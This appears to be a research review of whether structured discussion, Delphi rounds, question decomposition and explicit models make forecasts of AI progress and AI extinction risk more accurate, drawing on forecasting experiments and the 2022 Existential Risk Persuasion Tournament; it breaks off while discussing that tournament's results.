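# Do structured deliberation and explicit models improve forecasts about AI risk?

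## What is being forecast, and what would count as an improvement

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and how it will affect the world, including whether it will cause human extinction. Governments, funders and AI companies use these forecasts to plan. For decades the forecasts were mostly bare opinion, and their record was poor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older ones that had already failed.

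Forecasters have tried two remedies. In structured deliberation, they share their forecasts and reasons under set rules and may then revise their forecasts. With an explicit model, they write down quantities and rules that compute a forecast from stated inputs. Either remedy could make forecasts more accurate or merely bring them closer together. People easily take agreement as a sign of accuracy, because they can see agreement immediately but may have to wait years to learn the outcome.

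### Three targets

Forecasts of near-term AI progress are the easiest to check. The publication AI Digest asked 421 people what would happen in AI by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Evidence on such questions can arrive long before the outcome is known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, experts forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would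 complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Dates of milestones are harder because the usual milestone, human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. In one large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, resolves its AGI question when more than half of its own panelists agree that a system meeting a written definition exists. This makes the question resolvable in principle, though it has not resolved yet. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, supposing it does happen, a middle estimate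 of 2050.

The third target is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, by a date such as 2070 or 2100. People argue about this probability more than the other targets, although it is the hardest to check. Today, only forecasts of near-term progress have enough known outcomes to be scored in large numbers.

### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to what happened. Calibration is the narrower property that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so of all the events a person gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should occur. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose that three of ten events will happen. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which three will happen. Someone who gives 75% to four of the events, including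 the three that happen, and 0% to the other six is also perfectly calibrated, but correctly rules out six of the seven events that won't happen.

Agreement concerns only the forecasters, and how far apart their numbers lie. It can rise while the accuracy of the group falls. Say three people forecast a company's revenue at 10, 20 and 60 billion dollars, and the true figure turns out to be 30. Their average is exactly right. Now let them talk first, and let everyone settle on 20. Nobody is further from the truth than before, two of them are nearer, and the group's average has gone from perfect to a third too low. The arithmetic behind this is general:

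squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The error of the average forecast is the average individual error minus the diversity of the forecasts. Before the discussion it is 467 − 467 = 0, and afterwards it is 100 − 0 = 100. Discussion improves the average only if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, reports a similar effect. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and paid them for good estimates of facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times, seeing the others' estimates between rounds on some questions but not on others. When students saw estimates, their own converged and their confidence rose, but the group's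 error hardly changed, and the true value ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. This is a weaker result than a fall in accuracy, and when students saw only the group's average, the error fell slightly. The students also exchanged only numbers, not arguments. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the finding as surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback, in the form of statistics or arguments, improved accuracy.

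### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is again 0, but the score falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Both scores are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

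In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) gave this outcome a 2.3% chance in 2022, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The middle row below shows these forecasts rounded to 2% and 9%. The other rows change the size of the two forecasts but keep the ratio between them the same.

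| Two forecasts of an event that happens | Brier scores | Gap | Log scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 90% | 0.64 and 0.01 | 0.63 | −1.6 and −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2% and 9% | 0.96 and 0.83 | 0.13 | −3.9 and −2.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.02% and 0.09% | 0.9996 and 0.9982 | 0.0014 | −8.5 and −7.0 | 1.5 |

The Brier score uses the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, and any two small probabilities are about equally far from 1. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities, which is what people disagree about when they forecast catastrophes. A chance of one in a hundred justifies very different policies from a chance of one in ten thousand, but the two forecasts get nearly the same Brier score.

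Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives a sharper example from weather forecasting. An event happens one time in ten. One forecaster always says 0% and another always says 25%. The first gets the better average Brier score, because 0% is 10 points from the true frequency and 25% is 15 points from it, even though the first forecaster is calling a recurring event impossible. Jewson would drop the Brier score. That seems too strong for everyday questions, since a forecaster who said 10% would beat both. The logarithmic score also has a drawback, because a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) allows that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Overconfidence about extinction is dangerous, and Karger, Atanasov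 and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring there for this reason.

Some scholars want to punish underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could do far more harm. Karger and colleagues reject this because forecasters who face a lopsided penalty will overstate the risk, and readers will no longer know what those forecasters believe. Policymakers can weigh the harm from each kind of error after they have honest probabilities.

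### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which researchers gave the title to the top 2% of participants. Most of the questions were about geopolitics and resolved within about a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on FRI's repeated survey of that name, uses the word more generally for "historically accurate forecasters". Domain experts qualify through their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record.

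Superforecasters have shown that they can assign accurate probabilities to short-term political questions, but that skill may not carry over to long-term, vaguely worded questions about a new technology. AI researchers know what the systems do and why, but few have had their predictions scored. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other.

Karger and colleagues guessed that superforecasters would make the better predictions and that specialists might be better at picking early warning signs. They also suspected that specialists predict too many events that fit their theories and are slow to notice when things turn out differently. But on the 38 questions from FRI's 2022 tournament that had resolved when the institute analysed them, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate.

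### Forecasts that nobody can score

Suppose one person gives human extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, and another gives it 20%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, both will have given survival a high probability, 99% and 80%. An observer who began with equal trust in the two should therefore move only to about 55% trust in the first and 45% in the second, and cannot do so until 2100.

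Part of this difficulty is old. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that many people, citing Mill and Keynes, have doubted whether unique events have probabilities, while others reply that every event is unique in some way. Geopolitical forecasters can still be evaluated because they forecast hundreds of unique events and their scores can be added up. Extinction provides no comparable set of events, so researchers use substitutes, none of which fully solves the problem.

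Researchers can score long-run forecasters on short-run questions and trust the long-run views of those who do well, but this helps only if accurate and inaccurate forecasters disagree about the long run. In FRI's tournament data, correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same on questions about 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that, since the survey group was about right on benchmarks and its median date for human-level AI was 2030, one might "naively" conclude that the world is on track for 2030. That conclusion is naive because a person can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think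 benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

Another substitute is to check whether forecasts are coherent. A war within three years is at least as likely as a war within the first year, so it should not get a lower probability, but people do make errors of this kind. Karger and colleagues think such checks are especially valuable for events with probabilities near zero. An incoherent set of forecasts must contain a mistake, but every forecast in a coherent set may also be wrong, since 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 are as coherent as 20% and 40%.

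The last approach is to compare forecasters with each other, for instance by paying them to predict what another skilled group will say (reciprocal scoring). This gives feedback within days, but it measures how closely forecasts match other people's opinions. Karger and colleagues concede that convergence between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

### What a fair test needs

Testing whether deliberation improves forecasts requires knowing what people would have forecast without it. One way to estimate this is to record the same people's forecasts before and after. Karger and colleagues propose measuring the improvement as the reader's squared error before seeing an argument minus the squared error after. AI won gold on the Olympiad question, so a reader whom an argument had moved from 2% to 9% would have scored 0.13. If AI had not won gold, the same move would have scored about −0.008.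 Luck decides the result on a single question, so researchers need to apply the measure to many.

Before-and-after numbers are still not enough if much time passes between them, because news also changes people's minds. FRI asked its panel in mid-2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, even though the panel answers surveys without debating. If FRI had run a debate during those nine months, people would probably have credited the debate with the change.

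The remedy is to add a matched group that skips the discussion, ideally with people assigned to groups at random. Lorenz and colleagues did the equivalent by having students answer some questions five times without seeing anyone else's answers. An explicit model should be compared with the forecasts that its users, or people like them, would have made on the same questions without it.

There also have to be many questions, different enough to count as separate evidence. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the Olympiad, while experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters' four misses may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because a single mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress would produce all four.

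Few studies of AI forecasting come close to this standard. Most have no comparison group that made forecasts without the debate or the model, and forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be scored because there is no outcome to check them against.

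## What experiments on other subjects show about discussion, Delphi rounds and breaking questions down

Researchers have run few controlled tests of AI forecasting, but they have run such tests on other subjects. The best-known test on real forecasts took place in the IARPA tournament, which began in 2011 and had five university groups compete to predict world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry.

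### Teams in a forecasting tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which volunteers forecast 199 events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasons on a website. They also gave some volunteers in each arrangement 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

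The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.50. The columns show how early or late in the period a question was open people made the forecast.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
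| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In both years, teams did better than people working alone, and people with training did better than people without it. The teams' advantage grew as the end of a question approached. Compared with solo forecasters who had the same training in the same year, teams had scores that were 5% to 17% lower (better) in the first week and 17% to 38% lower in the last. We would expect this pattern if teams help mainly by sharing news. The advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how late people forecast and how often they updated.

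However, the researchers also taught the teams how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively, so the experiment can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of this training. The superforecasters' scores are even weaker evidence that teamwork helps, because the researchers picked these forecasters for their accuracy in the first year and had no equally good group working alone to compare them with.

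### Why individuals can improve while the average does not

The scores in the table belong to individual forecasters. Someone who can collect many forecasts cares more about the squared error of the average forecast, which equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. If x is one person's forecast, m is the mean forecast and y is the outcome (1 or 0), that person's error, x − y, equals (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives the variance plus the squared error of the average forecast, because deviations from a mean add up to zero and the cross term vanishes.

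Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens, and then talk. The table gives two ways the talk could go.

| | Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 10%, 30%, 80% | 0.447 | 0.087 | 0.36 |
| The high forecaster gives way | 25%, 30%, 35% | 0.492 | 0.002 | 0.49 |
| The high forecaster persuades the others | 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

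When the person at 80% gives way, the error of the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.49, and when that person persuades the others, it falls to 0.09. The spread almost vanishes in both cases, so an outsider who sees only how closely the group agrees can't tell which has happened.

The identity also settles part of a dispute about the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. The students' estimates converged after they saw each other's answers, but the group's error hardly changed. Farrell pointed out that the students' individual estimates had improved. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered that this had to happen, because if the error of the mean stays the same and the variance of the estimates falls, the average individual error falls by the same amount, even if the group has learned nothing about the truth.

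The same caution applies to the Good Judgment volunteers who worked alone but saw other people's forecasts. Their scores would have improved even if they had only moved their own forecasts towards the average.

### Small groups and dominant speakers

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk, whereas Lorenz's students exchanged numbers without reasons. They asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds for each. The audience then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

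The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so answering a second time does not explain the gain. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, and more accurate than the results of seven simple rules for combining those answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated shared reasoning highest among the ways they had reached agreement.

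Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. The groups therefore made different mistakes, which partly cancelled when the researchers averaged across groups. With only one or two groups, the result was no better than the plain average of their five or ten members' first guesses. So the experiment supports averaging the results of several separate discussions, but not holding a single discussion with everyone.

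In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) found that a single discussion did not reliably improve a group's estimate. They put 4,000 people into groups of 20 and gave each group one quantity to estimate. In half of the groups, members chatted freely for three minutes. In the other half, they only saw each other's numbers over several rounds. The group's mean moved closer to the truth in 54% of the chatting groups and 45% of the number-only groups, and neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

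Discussion improved a group's mean estimate in 69% of cases when most members started on the same side of the mean as the true answer, but in only 40% when most started on the other side. Becker and colleagues reason that a few people dominate an open discussion, and the most talkative members were hardly more accurate than the rest. The group's mean therefore moves towards the estimate of what is in effect a randomly chosen member, which tends to help if most members would pull the mean in the right direction.

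When people exchanged only numbers, their starting positions made little difference. Becker and Brackbill reported in 2017 that such exchanges reliably improve a group's accuracy when everyone has equal influence, but the larger experiment did not reproduce that result. The earlier gain had depended on accurate people changing their answers less than others did.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reach a similar conclusion from four older experiments with 2,885 participants. Unequal influence helps when a few wild overestimates distort the mean, and tends to hurt when the estimates are more evenly spread. For example, the first guesses by Lorenz's students at the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 had a mean of 838, but the true number was 198. The geometric mean, which wild guesses affect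 much less, was 174. Almost any discussion would look useful with a starting mean that bad, so some of the gains in this literature may be due more to the poor starting mean than to the discussion.

Discussion helps most when members know different things and can recognise good evidence when someone else presents it. It helps little when everyone shares the same bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that biased crowds then gather more tightly around the wrong value, which gives a false impression of agreement. Deference does similar damage, because a member with evidence the others lack may give way to someone more senior or more talkative.

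### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method is meant to let people share information without deferring to high-status members of the group. Participants give their estimates anonymously, a coordinator sends back a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and participants revise their estimates over several rounds.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of the experiments available at the time. Delphi groups beat a plain average of individual estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having any set of rules, not from Delphi's in particular.

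The comparison with plain averaging is fairly strong. The comparison with ordinary meetings is weaker, because a method only as good as meetings would still win at least five of six comparisons about one time in nine. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large the gains were. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, adds that there are few validation studies and that many omit relevant details of how they were run.

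A later variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets people talk but keeps their final estimates private. Experts first research a question and give a private best guess with a range. They then see how their answers compare with the others', discuss the evidence with a facilitator, and give a second private estimate. The organisers average the second estimates, and the experts don't have to agree.

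In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried this on 14 quantities that scientists would soon measure at the Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They randomly divided 76 participants among eight groups. The groups' averages almost always beat individuals' estimates, and both individuals and groups improved in the second round. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording that had led some participants to answer different questions without realising it. Every group went through the discussion, so the study can't separate its effect from that of extra time to think and look things up. The developers also report, in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, that IDEA has helped experts predict which research findings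 will replicate.

### Weighting experts and breaking questions down

One way to improve a forecast without discussion is to give more weight to experts who have shown they estimate well. Hemming and colleagues note that in many fields neither years of experience nor the respect of peers predicts who will give good estimates. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts answer the real questions along with others from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow enough to be informative and contain the truth about as often as the experts said they would. Experts who do badly may get no weight.

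Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as showing that weights of this kind can further improve group judgements. Such weights can work only if forecasters' skill persists from one question to the next. It does in geopolitics, where Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) report "surprisingly consistent" forecasting skill among 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts (*The psychology of intelligence analysis*).

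Another method is decomposition, in which a forecaster splits a hard quantity into parts, estimates each one and recombines them. For example, a forecaster can estimate what a country spends on school lunches by multiplying the number of pupils by the number of school days and the price of a lunch. Whether this helps depends on how well the forecaster knows the parts. If a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of 2 with independent errors, the product is typically wrong by a factor of only about 3.3. If each part is typically wrong by a factor of 5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16, and the direct guess is better. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so three estimates that are each double the true value give an answer eight times the true value.

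In experiments published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that breaking a question down made estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. On other problems, it often made estimates less accurate.

There is less evidence on forecasts of events. In their project's first year, the Good Judgment researchers trained some volunteers to imagine alternative futures and draw decision trees, which break a question into parts. These volunteers were more accurate than untrained ones but less accurate than those trained in probability and past frequencies. Their training also covered other things, such as avoiding probabilities that add up to more than 100%, so the decision trees alone may not explain the improvement.

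### Why honest people may still disagree

It seems that two reasonable people who exchange forecasts should end up with the same probability, and Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that under certain conditions they must. They have to start with the same prior probabilities and update correctly on their different private information. Their resulting probabilities for the event also have to be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

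The proof sorts all possible states of the world into bundles for each person, putting states in the same bundle if that person can't tell them apart. If it is common knowledge that Ann says 20%, there is a collection of states made up only of whole bundles of Ann's, and her probability is 20% in each. The probability of the event across the whole collection is then also 20%. The same collection is also made up only of whole bundles of Bob's, so if Bob says 60% in each of them, the probability across the collection is 60%. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, both figures can't be right.

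Each person treats the other's announcement as evidence. When Ann hears Bob say 60%, she learns that he has probably seen something she has not, so she revises her estimate. Bob hears her new number and revises his. They stop when another announcement would give neither of them new information.

Even then, they may not have learned everything they could from each other. Suppose Ann sees the toss of one fair coin, Bob sees the toss of another, and both are asked whether the coins match. Each will say 50% whatever they see, so they agree from the start, and exchanging probabilities won't change either forecast. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. This is a good reason to have forecasters exchange reasons as well as numbers.

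Real disputes rarely meet Aumann's conditions. People start from different priors, and the theorem doesn't imply that these will converge. Ann may doubt that Bob weighs evidence properly, or suspect that he is repeating what his colleagues think. They may also understand the question differently, as some of the reef experts did. So if people still disagree after a long and honest debate, that doesn't prove either side is stubborn.

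### Language models that deliberate

Researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models, where a group can consist of copies of the same forecaster. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 questions on politics, economics, technology and science. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. The researchers compared each group's median forecast before and after the revision.

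When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same information, their log loss (the negative of the logarithmic score, so lower is better) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. The typical probability the group gave to what actually happened rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. The gain was about the same size when each model had different information, but it was not statistically significant. When the group was three copies of one model, working together made scores slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suspect that copies share the same errors and so can't offer each other a different view.

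The gain for mixed groups is small, and its p-value of 0.017 would not be significant after the usual correction for running four tests. The researchers had expected models to benefit from pooling different facts, which is the most obvious mechanism, but the experiment failed to test this because the facts they supplied did not improve the models' forecasts even before deliberation.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies discuss 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, both group winners and knockout matches, until they agreed on forecasts. The average of four such group forecasts was more accurate than the average of twelve independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the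 models had no news from the months before the tournament. But favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so a procedure that only made the models more confident in favourites might also have scored well.

Gemini alone forecast the World Cup better than the mixed group did, and Claude alone beat the group at judging conference papers. The researchers could not have known in advance which model would be best at either task. They also tested copies of one model on judging papers and on estimating the number of disks in a jar, and again found no gain from deliberation. Stronger models have since replaced the ones both teams used, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds in the best systems. The agreement between the two experiments with copies is more interesting than the size of either gain, because it fits the view that discussion works by exposing forecasters to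 errors they do not share.

### How far this carries to AI

Questions about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues are much like those in the Good Judgment tournament, which stayed open for 102 days on average. In both cases, news arrives, different people see different parts of it, and forecasters soon learn who was right. It is reasonable to expect teams, training in probability and weighting forecasts by track record to help on such questions, even though the experiments covered other subjects.

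Forecasts of AI in 2070 or 2100 differ from the forecasts in these experiments. Teams had the smallest advantage in the first week of a question, when little relevant news had arrived, and a forecaster asked about 2100 will have little relevant news for decades. Probability training teaches people to look up how often similar events have happened, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which past events are similar. Weighting forecasts by track record would change little, because short-run accuracy was only weakly related to estimates of long-term risk in FRI's tournament.

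Becker's result suggests a further problem with small probabilities. Suppose nine people give a catastrophe a 1% chance and one gives it 30%, so the mean is 3.9%. An open discussion will probably pull the mean down towards 1%, whether or not the majority has better evidence. That improves the forecast if the catastrophe does not happen and makes it worse if it does. Becker and colleagues studied estimates of quantities, not probabilities, so this is an extrapolation, but it is still a reason to record everyone's forecast before the discussion starts and to run several separate groups.

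Decomposition helps most with extreme and uncertain quantities, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. But the method relies on people knowing the parts better than the whole. Most people can estimate the price of a school lunch, but it is much less clear that anyone can estimate the chance that a future AI system would seek power, or that humans would fail to stop it, better than the overall risk.

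## The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts debated the chances of human extinction and lesser catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other causes. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director Ezra Karger said that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found no earlier systematic attempt to ask a large group about all these risks together. Karger had also hoped that discussion would bring the views of superforecasters and experts closer together, but he said persuasion turned out to be "largely a wash".

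### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote with Bridget Williams. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers, but completion and dropout figures show that the post is right. *Deep Analysis*, in which the language model Claude compares two versions of the XPT paper, quotes a footnote from the published version saying that 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. A commenter on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Those rates match the post's numbers, whereas the reversed numbers would give 10% and 56%.

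FRI's analysts chose the experts from more than 500 people who had expressed interest, based on their publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

It's hard to say which way this selection pushed the results. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who stayed may have been more worried than most. Karger also suspects some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend four months forecasting them.

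### Four stages

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined online teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and members could update one last time.

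Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, writing about five million words in all. Each person submitted their own forecasts throughout, so participants didn't have to agree.

All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and as extinction only if it ended humanity. The organisers spent about six months on such definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money would go into the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

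The design borrowed heavily from Delphi. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note two differences: participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw each other's forecasts and reasons earlier than they would in many Delphi studies. A bigger limitation for judging the effect of discussion is that all the forecasters went through the same four stages, so FRI had no matched group of superforecasters and experts who kept forecasting alone over the same months.

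### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For the short-run questions, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be divided using a proper scoring rule. To encourage good arguments, it also gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

Neither reward motivates people to be accurate about 2100. For questions about that year, FRI used reciprocal scoring. It asked each participant for their own probability, their prediction of what superforecasters would say, and their prediction of what experts would say. It paid for accuracy only on the two predictions.

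The method relies on each forecaster thinking that the other group is good at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains it as a matching game. Several teams have to guess each other's answers without communicating, so they need a natural answer to converge on. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, the truth is the obvious candidate.

There is also a more exact argument. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and knows that the other group has seen a test result that she hasn't. The test gives an alarm 75% of the time if the event is coming and 25% of the time if it isn't. If the group started from the same 10%, an alarm will have moved it to 25%, and no alarm will have moved it to 3.6%. From where she stands, the chance of an alarm is 30%. Her best prediction of the group's answer is therefore

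0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.6% = 10%

which is her own probability. She doesn't know what the group has learned, but she has no reason to expect it to move her estimate up rather than down. So a payment for predicting the group's answer is also a payment for working out her own.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions whose answers would soon be known. It randomly divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. The first group got no reward for accuracy, the second got bonuses under a proper scoring rule, and the third got bonuses for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

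That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, and that they put the effort into the right task when the target group is accurate. But nobody has a proven record of forecasting extinction, as superforecasters do for short-run questions. If superforecasters and experts both put a risk at 1% when the evidence supports 20%, everyone who predicts 1% gets a perfect score. A person who notices the error would score worse by reporting her own estimate. If she believes the risk is 20% but correctly expects the group to answer 1%, her squared error would be 0.036 for predicting 20% and zero for predicting 1%.

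FRI avoided part of this problem by asking people separately for their own beliefs, and it used those answers for its headline estimates. So nobody would earn or lose money based on the tournament's best-known numbers, the probabilities of extinction by 2100.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the lower numbers are more reliable. The final medians for extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Someone who believes 0.4% and assumes that everyone else does too misses these medians by 0.02 and 2.6 percentage points. Someone who believes 25% and makes the same assumption misses both by more than 20 points. The first person would seem better at judging other people's views, even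 though both are equally bad at it.

### How far apart the groups ended

The table shows the final median probabilities for 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the first two rows, which include experts from all fields.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
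| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |

Experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about natural causes (the last row), for which there is a long record of past events. Their agreement rules out the simple explanation that experts always give higher numbers or handle small probabilities worse.

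Experts and superforecasters differed more on AI, in percentage points, than on any other risk. Both groups considered AI the risk most likely to cause extinction, although *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* shows that superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%).

To see how discussion affected the forecasts, we also need those from the first stage. Karger reported first-stage medians for extinction from AI by 2100, but not for catastrophe.

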